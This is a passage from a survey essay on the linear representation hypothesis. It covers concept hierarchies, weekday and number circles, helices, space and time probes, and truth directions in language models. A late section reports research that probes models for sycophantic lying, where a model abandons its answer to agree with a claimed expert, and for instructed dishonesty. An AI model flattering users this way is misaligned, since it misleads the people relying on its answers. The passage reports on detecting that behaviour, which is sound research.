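so blegg · (lant − blegg) = 0. The invented hierarchy passes the test exactly, and it would do so for any choice of words. (Golechha and colleagues add the vectors instead of averaging them, which would give −2, but averaging rescues their point.) The zero arises because the child's words are also among the parent's words. Park and colleagues derive the same result in an appendix to their 2024 paper.

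That paper includes several controls for this. In the first, Park and colleagues replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from 0. But Lee and colleagues point out that this would happen anyway. If m is the vector for "mammal" and r is the vector for an unrelated category, then m · r is about 0, so (m − r) · r is about −r · r, which is negative. If the two vectors have equal length, the cosine is about −0.71. True parents do differ from random categories in this control, but shared words are enough to produce that difference.

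Shuffling the output vectors among the words is a better control, because it removes meaning but preserves the dimension, the whitening and the overlap between word lists. Parents and children remained perpendicular after shuffling, which supports the objection. Park and colleagues then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. With this change, the cosines fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled vectors but stayed near 0 for the real ones. Shuffling also eliminated the similarity between siblings such as mammals and birds.

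These last two results answer much of the objection, since neither dimension nor whitening can account for them. But they support a narrower conclusion than the theory, namely that words in a category share a component that extends to words outside the sample, and that a subcategory's words share it to about the same degree as the category's other words. The polytopes are much weaker evidence, because any four vectors form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a common plane, which is very unlikely in 2,048 dimensions.

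In the 2024 theory, one can steer both ways between joy and sadness along a single direction, even if their vectors are perpendicular. The contrast between two values is the difference between their vectors, so moving along joy minus sadness favours joy and moving the other way favours sadness. This weakens Golechha and colleagues' argument that such steering is impossible if opposites are perpendicular.

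*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that the hierarchical structure is real and robust but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions. It uses how often words appear near each other to predict that the directions of greatest variation will separate broad branches of WordNet first and finer ones later. The prediction held for both simple word vectors and language models. If the paper's argument is right, a model could reflect the hierarchy without having the separate, independently adjustable parts that Park and colleagues describe.

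### Replacing word pairs with pairs of prompts

Single-token pairs can't capture many concepts, such as whether a sentence is true. "The earth is flat" is false, but no single word in it makes it false. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, add that a word pair can be ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" differ in gender but also in first letter and rank in a deck of cards.

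They use pairs of prompts instead, such as a question with a correct answer and the same question with an incorrect one. Each pair gives a displacement δᵢ between two activations. Nguyen and Leng assume that, once scaled to length 1, the displacements scatter symmetrically around the concept's true direction, following a distribution that resembles a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. The most likely direction is then that of

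δ₁/‖δ₁‖ + δ₂/‖δ₂‖ + …,

where ‖δᵢ‖ is the length of δᵢ. This differs from a difference-in-means direction only in that long displacements don't count for more. For the displacements (10, 0) and (0, 1), the mean points almost entirely along the first axis, whereas the new formula gives (1, 1).

Nguyen and Leng used six question-and-answer examples to compute a direction for truthfulness in three Llama 2 chat models, then used it to choose among the answers in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Their method scored 59.7%, 56.2% and 71.1% for the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. An earlier method, which takes the direction of greatest variation, scored 58.2%, 54.2% and 69.8%. Standard prompting scored between 29.9% and 35.9%. Most of the improvement over prompting therefore comes from reading the activations, and their formula for the direction adds one or two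 points.

Nguyen and Leng also tried a version that measures length after whitening, as the causal inner product would suggest. Whitening barely changed the directions, and both versions were close to the difference in means. They attribute this to Llama 2's output vectors already being spread fairly evenly in all directions. That may also be why the ordinary inner product worked so well for Park and colleagues in Llama 2. A model such as Gemma 2B, where the two inner products disagree, would better test whether the causal one matters.

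This framework no longer needs word pairs, but it still treats each concept as binary because it requires a contrasting prompt. It also assumes linearity instead of testing it. If the displacements for a concept pointed in several unrelated directions, the formula would still return a single direction. Researchers would have to test separately whether that direction predicts or changes anything.

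### Replacing opposites with lists of attributes

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) describes a category by the attributes its members share. A bird might be something that has feathers, lays eggs and can fly, and an eagle might be a bird that can also hunt. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and an object has the attribute if its projection onto that direction exceeds the threshold. The objects with a given attribute therefore lie on one side of a flat boundary, and a category is the region where all its attributes hold. One category is a kind of another if its region lies inside the other's. The eagle region lies inside the bird region because eagles meet all the conditions for birds and one more.

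These categories form a lattice, meaning that any two have a most general subcategory in common (their meet) and a most specific category that contains both (their join). Xiong proves that directions with thresholds always produce a lattice. Every table of objects and yes-or-no attributes also produces one, even a random table, so the theorem is not evidence about language models. The hypothesis is informative only if the lattice recovered from a model resembles a meaningful one.

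Xiong estimated attribute directions in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, using objects from five parts of WordNet: animals, plants, food, events and cognition. WordNet doesn't list attributes, so GPT-4o proposed them and decided which objects had which. The directions had F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false attributes, between 69.7% and 83.2%. Random directions scored about 50% or slightly less. All three models did better on animals, plants and food than on the more abstract domains, events and cognition. Among Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones improved most on the abstract domains.

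Recovering "is a kind of" relations was harder. Xiong counted category A as a kind of B if A had high projections on B's prominent attributes. This gave F1 scores of 77.1% for animals in Llama and 68.3% for events. In Mistral, the score for plants was 57.1%, lower than the 60.5% of a simpler baseline built from averages.

The examples of joins and meets are also mixed. For "dog" and "wolf", the highest-ranked joins include "predator", "animal" and "canine", which cover both. Their meet should contain only things that are both dogs and wolves, but the top results include "hound", "puppy" and "terrier". The top results for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" include "pony" and "stallion". Xiong regards such results as refined intersections, but they look more like neighbours of the first word. On average over 200 pairs per domain, however, the method ranked the correct meets and joins higher than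 the baselines did.

The lattice hypothesis allows categories with any number of values and no opposites, but its attributes are still binary. Xiong did not steer the models, so the results show what information can be read from the activations, not whether the models use it.

### Beyond single words and the last layer

Both theories by Park and colleagues depend on the formula that links the last activation to the output vectors. They apply to single tokens and support no definite conclusions about earlier layers, where the formula does not hold. In the 2024 paper, Park and colleagues call the geometry of internal layers an important open question.

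The later frameworks remove these limits only in part. Nguyen and Leng can compute a direction from whole prompts at any layer, but to check that steering doesn't change other concepts, they returned to the word pairs of Park and colleagues and the last layer of Llama 2 7B. Xiong averages over tokens and so can handle "German shepherd", but takes activations only from the last layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) goes further by fitting a linear map from a specific concept's activation at an earlier layer to its parent's activation at a later one. This also works for names with several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", whose parent is "baseball player". However, the existence of such a map is a different claim from perpendicularity, and could be true where perpendicularity fails.

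*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (2026) tests perpendicularity outside the vocabulary. It applies a version of the estimator from the 2024 paper to activations on texts about mathematical concepts, in two reasoning models, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-32B. For 120 pairs of a concept and a more general one (its parent), the cosine that should have been 0 was between −0.67 and −0.68. With a random concept in place of the parent, it was −0.70, close to the −0.71 expected for perpendicular vectors of equal length. A concept's vector therefore had almost nothing in common with its parent's, and using the vectors to tell which of two concepts contains the other worked about as well as chance. Mathematical structures are an unusual domain, and the estimator differs from the original, but the result is what one would expect if the perpendicularity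 in WordNet depended on shared word lists and the similarity of everyday words.

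## Days, numbers and other ordered or cyclic concepts

In Park and colleagues' theory of categories, seven values need six dimensions, and no pair of values has to be closer together than any other pair. Weekdays also have an order, since Tuesday is nearer to Monday than Thursday is. A model could capture that order in only two dimensions by placing the days on a circle. Researchers have found circles and other curves for weekdays, months, numbers, dates and places. These curves are the main evidence that some features need more than one dimension, but researchers disagree about what they mean and whether models calculate with them.

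### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a model places Monday at (1, 0) and each later day 360°/7, or about 51°, further round a circle of radius 1. Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Both have a projection of 0.62 on Monday's direction, so this projection doesn't distinguish the day after Monday from the day before it. The same is true of Wednesday and Saturday (both −0.22) and of Thursday and Friday (both −0.90). Tilting the direction by 10° towards Tuesday gives every day a different value, but the days are then out of order. From highest to lowest, they are Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday and Friday.

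A linear probe can still pick out each day. Only Monday's projection onto the Monday direction exceeds 0.8, and the same threshold isolates every other day along its own direction. So seven perfect probes would not show that the model has seven separate features.

Because the days lie on a circle, no single steering vector can advance every day by one. Subtracting Monday from Tuesday gives (−0.38, 0.78). Adding this to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.21), which is still nearest in angle to Thursday and has moved towards Wednesday, not Friday. The model would instead have to rotate the activation by 51°, which is still a linear function.

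### Finding circles with sparse autoencoders

Engels and colleagues searched for such shapes without deciding in advance which concepts to look for. They reasoned that if a feature needs a plane, a sparse autoencoder could describe it with two directions, but both would have to be active at once, which training penalises. The autoencoder is more likely to learn many directions spread around the plane. Neighbouring directions have high cosine similarity, so grouping all the learned directions by similarity should collect them into one cluster. Engels and colleagues then rewrote the activations using one cluster at a time and examined the shapes that resulted. (Whether sparse autoencoders recover curved shapes in general is a separate question.)

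In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a loop, in three separate clusters. Mistral 7B also had loops for weekdays and months. The loops usually appeared in the second and third directions of greatest variation. The first direction tracked intensity, which determined the loop's radius, so the whole shape resembled a cone. This fits Olah's condition that a more intense feature has a longer vector.

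Real activations rarely split perfectly into parts that are independent or never active together, so Engels and colleagues measured two quantities to judge how reducible each cluster was. The first is how much information one coordinate gives about the other, minimized over all rotations, which is high for a circle. The second is the largest share of activations that a projection, after a shift, can bring close to zero, which is high when the feature is several features that are not active at the same time. Out of 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, the three loops ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a score combining the two. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few other interpretable multidimensional features.

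### Changing the day on the circle

Engels and colleagues next tested whether models use the circles. They gave three models 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of seven days and seven durations, and the equivalent 144 problems for months.

| Model | Weekday problems solved (of 49) | Month problems solved (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
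| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does about as well as guessing, so having a circle is not enough to solve the problems.

Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the weekday token's activation in Llama and Mistral to a point on a circle. They replaced that point with another day's, set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. In early layers, this worked almost as well as copying the whole activation from a prompt with the other day. They also moved the point inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle stores the day.

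A plane taken from the sparse autoencoder also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average gap between the scores of the old and new answers was −2.01 with this plane and −2.58 with one fitted to the weekday prompts (a negative gap favours the new answer). When reused at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, but the fitted one gave 0.03. The autoencoder's plane therefore appears to be less specific to one layer.

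Engels and colleagues call the circle linear in one sense, because it lies in a small linear subspace of activation space, and non-linear in another, because that subspace has two dimensions instead of one. Their result contradicts the strong claim if that claim is that every feature lies along a line, but not if it is that nearly all do. The result is compatible with the weak claim and with the claim that activations are sums across small subspaces.

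### A ring or seven separate states?

Experiments on Mistral by Engels and colleagues suggest that the angle around the weekday circle represents continuous time, not just seven separate days. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday, while phrases such as "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They grouped the questions by correct answer and averaged the layer 28 activations in each group. They then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages as a manifold, meaning a curve or surface on which the values of a concept lie. Next, they moved the activation from one day's average to another's, either along this curve or in a straight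 line. The model's preferred answer passed through the days in order when they followed the curve. When they took the straight line instead, probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any one day.

The model's output probabilities also formed a ring, because most of the probability not given to the correct day went to the days next to it. Distances along the activation ring and the output ring had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.89 when Wurgaft and colleagues measured straight-line distances between activations. For people's ages, which form an open curve, the figures were 0.999 and 0.36. In a reverse test, they searched for activations that would make the output follow its own ring, and the path they found was closer to the activation ring than to a straight line. These results contradict the assumption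 that strengthening a fixed steering vector moves a concept through its intermediate values. They don't show that steering vectors fail to reach the target, since both paths end at the same activation.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, challenge the continuous interpretation. They steered the weekday token at layer 2 of the same model, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." As they moved the activation around the ring at constant speed, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The same happened at layer 2 with the prompts from Wurgaft and colleagues. At layer 28, the change was smoother. That layer is near the end of Llama's 32, so its activations translate fairly directly into output scores. A smooth path there may produce smooth probabilities even if the model doesn't represent any time between Monday and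 Tuesday.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for inputs that fall between the days:

- **Clock time.** Prompts such as "It was 9:00 on Monday" moved activations by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "notably dusty", produced shifts of similar size.
- **The predicted hour.** In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving up to halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same length in the direction from early to late, with its component along the ring removed, changed it by one to two hours.
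- **Uncertainty.** "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" pulled the activation towards the centre of the ring but not around it. When the sentence favoured neither day, activations were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when it named one with certainty.

In web text, activations for the same weekday were widely scattered. But when Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days into every excerpt and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions, the activations formed seven tight clusters. Each excerpt's context had mostly shifted all seven days by the same vector. This supports the claim that representations combine by addition, which Olah considered the essential part of the hypothesis.

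The sensitivity results are less consistent than the clustering results. In Llama, a small movement along the ring had 3.7 times as much effect at a point between two days as at a day. For movements in all directions taken together, the ratio was only 1.12 in Llama and 1.01 in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that naturally occurring activations lie where small changes have little effect, and they concede that low sensitivity is not a fully reliable sign of such activations. They also point out that weekdays are an easy case for discreteness, and they did not test a continuous concept such as colour.

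The clock and natural-text results make it hard to defend the view that the weekday ring is continuous, but they do not show that the days lie on a single line. They are consistent with the model having seven yes-or-no features, each one-dimensional, whose directions lie close to a plane and are far from perpendicular to one another. Olah proposed continuity as the test in such cases, and the weekday ring seems to fail it.

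### Adding days as ordinary numbers

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating halfway around its circle of months. Small transformers trained only on modular arithmetic, by contrast, often solve it by rotating around a circle.

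Feucht and colleagues found that the model combines its inputs at layer 18, on the last token. The month circle was present on the month's own token throughout the model. The last token already held the information that determines the answer after layer 18, but no circle for the answer appeared there until layers 22 to 25. To identify this information, they copied the relevant part of the activation between prompts. Copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", about as reliably as it answered ordinary month questions. Copying it from "six months after August" into an addition problem produced 14, or sometimes 114. Copying from month questions into addition problems gave the expected sum, with or without the extra hundred, in over 60% of cases.

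Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but copying them into addition problems led to different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a position in the year. Copying also revealed the correct sum for 63% of the month questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, so some of its mistakes came after the addition.

Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one multi-layer perceptron. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in that perceptron to zero cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons respond to the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit base-10 numbers rather than weeks or years.

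This contradicts the idea that Llama adds days and months by moving around their circles, but it is consistent with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which changed the circle on the input token. Later layers could read the day from that circle and then convert it to a number. The finding also doesn't support the view that features are one-dimensional, since the base-10 cycles are circles too. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and only questions that add a number of hours, days or months.

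### Numbers on a helix

Researchers had already found these cycles in ordinary arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number a as a fixed matrix times the list

(a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), cos(2πa/T₂), sin(2πa/T₂), …),

with the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first entry increases steadily with a, while the others go around circles. With one circle, the shape is a helix, like a spiral staircase. With several, Kantamneni and Tegmark call it a generalized helix.

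The circles let a model add by rotating. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36°, so 27 has an angle of 972°, which is 252° after removing full turns. The angle of 35 is 1,260°, or 180°. The two angles add up to 432°, or 72°, which is the angle of 2, the last digit of 62. The longer periods help to determine the tens. The shorter ones help to separate the right answer from nearby numbers. When Feucht and colleagues switched off two neurons that track whether a sum is odd or even, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

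Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix model by taking a prompt with the wrong number and replacing that number's activation with the activation that the helix predicts for the right number. The table shows how much this raised the right answer's score in GPT-J, at the layer where the rise was largest. The last column shows the rise from using the nine directions of greatest variation instead of the helix.

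| Problem | Whole activation | Helix | Nine directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| Remainder when dividing a by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Find x if x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix does well on addition and subtraction but falls behind on three other problems, so models probably store something about numbers that the helix leaves out. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect on addition, which suggests that the good results don't come from the formula's flexibility.

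Kantamneni and Tegmark present the helix as evidence against the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis. It contradicts the claim that each feature is one-dimensional, at least if the value of a number counts as one feature. But some of the helix may split into independent parts under the test from Engels and colleagues. If all numbers from 0 to 99 are equally common, whether a number is odd is independent of its remainder on division by 5. The circle with period 5 doesn't split further in this way. The helix also supports the weak claim, because its first entry is a direction that tracks a number's size.

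### Training a model to use the helix

If the helix helps models to add, providing it during training should make addition easier to learn. Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026) tested this in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* by adding a term to the training objective that rewards a model for arranging its activations for the numbers in the same relative positions as points on a helix. The term doesn't prescribe the activations themselves.

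They trained models with 53 million parameters on web text containing a small share of addition problems. The helix raised accuracy on problems that never occurred in training from 18% to 70%, averaged over the whole of training. A helix with the numbers placed in random order gave no gain, and it lowered accuracy by 23.6 points in a setting with more arithmetic. The random version also gives each number its own point in a space of the same size, so the gain must depend on where each number sits on the helix.

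The shape also has to suit the calculation. Adding 5 is the same rotation for every starting number, but the rotation for multiplying by 5 depends on the starting number. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model that was still learning arithmetic, the helix raised accuracy on addition and subtraction by 12 to 21 points and lowered it on multiplication by 11 to 12 points. Imposing the helix on a trained model without further training didn't help. But replacing a number's coordinates in the helix with those of another number ruined the model's addition, so the model used them.

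These results are evidence against treating numbers as unrelated features, each with its own direction, but they provide less evidence for the helix in particular. A separate circle for each digit worked almost as well, with 84.9% accuracy compared with 88.2% for the helix. The helix also added little when the model received each digit as a separate token, which suggests that it helps mainly by encoding that 47 is four tens and seven units. Among 36 kinds of concept, only numbers and months gained reliably from a shape that did not itself encode the answers.

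### Reading places and dates with a line

Some ordered concepts look much more like directions. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted linear probes to the activations of Llama 2 and Pythia models on tens of thousands of names of places, people, works and headlines. A linear probe on Llama 2 70B explained 91% of the variation in latitude and longitude for places around the world, and 84% of the variation in the years when historical figures died. Nonlinear probes barely did better, at 93% and 84%. The linear probe did much worse on places in New York City, many of which are obscure, explaining only 36% of the variation.

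Gurnee and Tegmark raise an objection to their own result. The model might store only which country each place is in, with one direction per country. A latitude probe could then put every place at roughly the right latitude by giving France's direction a weight of 46, Nigeria's a weight of 9, and so on, even though the model did not represent latitude itself.

They therefore left whole countries out when fitting the probes. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Guessing would give 50%. For Llama 2 70B, the error rose from 7.1% to 16.4% for places in the omitted countries. The probe tended to put these countries in the right direction relative to others but not in the right position. For historical figures, leaving out a century raised the error only from 11.5% to 11.9%. The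 objection is more serious for places than for dates, although features that cross national borders or centuries could still produce such results.

These probes are evidence that linear readout works for continuous quantities, not just concepts with two opposed values. But they don't show whether the activations for dates or places follow a straight line or a curve.

### Why a line might bend

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a theory of such curves. The theory assumes that an activation is a sum of components from small subspaces, and that within each subspace a concept's values match directions one to one and continuously. The directions then have the same overall form as the concept. A stretch of time becomes a curve with two ends, and the yearly cycle becomes a loop, though either may bend. The theory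 predicts only seven points for a concept with seven values, so the discrete weekday ring is not a counterexample.

A curve can be more useful than a line because later layers take weighted sums of the activation. Let z run from 0 to 1 across a century. If the model stores z along a straight line, a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily with z, so it can't single out the middle of the century. If the model stores z on the curve (z, z²) instead, the weights (1, −1) give z − z², which is 0 at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. If the curve has more bends, weighted sums can pick out shorter periods.

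The theory also relates distances in activation space to distances between a concept's values. Modell and colleagues assume that, for nearby values a distance d apart, the cosine similarity of their directions is g(d²) for some function g that falls as d² grows from 0. Since a direction has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself, g(d²) is about 1 + g′(0)d² when d is small, where g′(0) is the slope of g at 0. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the distance itself is about

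d × √(−2g′(0)).

Adding up many such short steps shows that lengths along the curve are proportional to distances in the concept. Straight-line distances may not be proportional, because the curve may bend back towards itself. Wurgaft and colleagues measured a similar relationship between activations and outputs, but the theory does not include those outputs.

Modell and colleagues found that GPT-2 represents the years of the twentieth century along a winding curve, in almost exactly chronological order (rank correlation above 0.99). They also found that the weekday and month loops in Mistral bend through a third dimension, which the usual two-dimensional plots don't show, so even these loops are not quite flat circles. Correlations in training text can produce circular arrangements, so the shape alone doesn't show what a model uses it for.

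Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, reanalyzed the data from Gurnee and Tegmark with a probe that searches for the functions of a date or location that a weighted sum of the activation can predict best, rather than using a target fixed in advance. The probe then identifies the directions in which the model stores these functions. In Llama 2 7B, it found many such functions, and the activations predicted some of them more precisely than they predicted the date or location itself. The functions are enough to roughly separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, as well as many US states.

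A linear probe can therefore read dates from this model's activations even though the dates lie along a curve. The curvature contradicts the claim that a date is a single one-dimensional feature. When Modell changed the activations for songs, films and books by adding vectors that follow the curve, the model's completions shifted towards the chosen release years. This is evidence that the model uses the curve as well as storing information along it.

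## Truth and other concepts without a clean opposite

Researchers can look up a book's release year or a city's latitude, so they agree on what a probe should predict. Truth and honesty are harder to isolate because no two texts differ in truth alone. Changing "Paris is in France" to "Paris is in Japan" makes the sentence false, but it also changes the country and pairs two names that rarely appear together. Researchers therefore compare two groups of texts and hope that all other differences average out. If they don't, the resulting direction mixes the concept with topic, wording or tone, and different texts may give a different direction for the same concept.

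### Two contrast sets for honesty

Suppose a model reads reviews of student essays, and its activations have two entries: the first is 1 for an honest review and −1 for a dishonest one, and the second is 2 for criticism and −2 for praise. One researcher collects reviews of bad essays, so the honest reviews are critical and the dishonest ones flattering. The average activation is (1, 2) for the honest reviews and (−1, −2) for the dishonest ones, a difference of (2, 4). Another researcher collects reviews of good essays, where the honest reviews give praise and the dishonest ones give criticism. The difference is then (1, −2) − (−1, 2) = (2, −4). Both researchers would call their result the honesty direction, but the cosine between the two is −0.6. The table shows the readings each researcher gets by halving their difference vector and using it as probe weights.

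| Review | Activation | Reading with weights (1, 2) | Reading with weights (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism of a bad essay | (1, 2) | 5 | −3 |
| False praise of a bad essay | (−1, −2) | −5 | 3 |
| Honest praise of a good essay | (1, −2) | −3 | 5 |
| False criticism of a good essay | (−1, 2) | 3 | −5 |

Each probe correctly classifies every review of its own kind of essay, including new reviews, and misclassifies every review of the other kind. The model still has an honesty direction, which is the first axis. Pooling the two sets in equal numbers gives the averages (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the difference between them lies exactly along that axis.

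*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) describes a real contrast set with this problem. Nabi looked for a direction that separates reasoning from factual recall in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, by contrasting mathematics problems with trivia questions. At first, text length alone identified the group about 96.5% of the time. Matching the lengths of 200 texts from each group cut that to 65%. A single direction still classified 99.75% of the texts correctly, but a classifier that saw only which words each text contained got 96% right. The direction may therefore track mathematical vocabulary, and Nabi claims only that it separates these two groups of texts.

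### True and false sentences about cities

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported that nonlinear classifiers could separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Marks and Tegmark then presented evidence that a linear probe was enough. They used unambiguous sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", negated versions of them, and pairs of such sentences joined by "and". They used activation patching to choose where in the model to probe, and found that truth directions carried over to other topics and sentence structures.

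Levinstein and Herrmann showed that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Liu, Chen and colleagues in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets worked across tasks.

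Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation for the negation failure in 2024. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. On their account, the part of the activation that depends on truth is

τ t_G + τp t_P,

where t_G is a general truth direction and t_P is a second vector whose sign flips under negation. Affirmative statements alone give the direction t_G + t_P. On a negated statement, the reading along that direction is

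τ (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = τ (‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²).

If t_P is longer than t_G, this has the wrong sign, and the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. The essay example has the same form, with lengths 1 and 2, so the reading for honest praise is 1 − 4 = −3. A probe along t_G alone would handle both affirmative and negated statements if t_G is perpendicular to t_P. Truth can therefore be linearly readable even if probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones.

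Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the test on Marks and Tegmark's sentences at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured transfer by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one. Probes trained on affirmative statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both.

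The relative sizes of the two vectors changed to match. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%, and t_G dominated in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional account describes a transition between stages of the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth.

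They interpret the early direction as a sign that probes pick up sentence polarity. More exactly, τp is 1 for these sentences whenever the city and country belong together, whether or not the sentence contains "not". The early probe may therefore detect only that "Paris" goes with "France", before the model has processed the negation.

The choice of layer could also explain some of the conflicting results. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion, proposing that transfer depends more on the model than on the probe. It trains probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tests them on the negated versions, in Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Poulis and colleagues summarise the results as strong transfer for simple logical changes but weaker transfer for question-answering datasets. The paper probes each model at a single layer,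 so its negation results may depend partly on where that layer falls in the transition.

### Harder statements and different prompts

Poulis and colleagues next kept the subject the same and made the statements harder to check. One set contained sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes trained on these sentences reached an AUROC of 0.82, but probes trained on a version with two cities reached 0.57 on the longer lists. In arithmetic, probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

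The 0.82 shows that the model had some linearly readable information about the longer lists, so the probe from the shorter lists must have used a different direction. The arithmetic result is harder to interpret because Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could identify "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" as true. If it couldn't, it had no truth value for any probe to find, linear or not. The harder statements were also longer, which could have affected the probes.

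Putting a question such as "Is the following correct?" before the statement also changed the truth direction. For simple facts, the directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular, while differently worded questions gave similar directions. The question sometimes improved transfer. Probes trained on one-operation arithmetic had an average AUROC on simple facts of 0.96 without the question and 1.0 with it.

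In *Context Matters*, Agarwal, Navani and Barez (2025) examined how well probes and steering generalise for a wider set of concepts, including hallucination, sycophancy, pessimism and truthfulness. Lee and colleagues count this study as support for linear representations and report that both methods worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Poulis and colleagues found that arithmetic and counting became readable at much later layers than simple facts, which is a reason not to rely on one layer for every concept.

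### Kinds of truth and kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but did little better than guessing on two kinds of lying (AUROC of about 0.55).

The first was sycophantic lying. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a short biography of a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's. But a model might switch because it treats an expert's opinion as evidence. If so, it would not represent the new answer as false, and a truth probe should not flag it.

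In the second test, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies because they violated the user's expectations. Probes trained with these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Reversing the labels gives 0.72, so the probes had picked up something about literal truth with the opposite sign. This failure comes at least partly from the definition of a lie, so it is weak evidence against a linear representation of truth.

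A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues take this to show that general truth directions exist even when probes trained on one dataset miss them. They then trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this. The first five directions, all perpendicular to one another, each worked across the datasets. After removing these and others shared by only some datasets, they found further directions that each worked on one dataset and were close to chance on the rest. They call this a spectrum of directions from general to specific.

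Ordinary cosine similarity between two probes was a mediocre guide to transfer, explaining 56% of the variation in AUROC. Ying and colleagues explained 98% with

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)],

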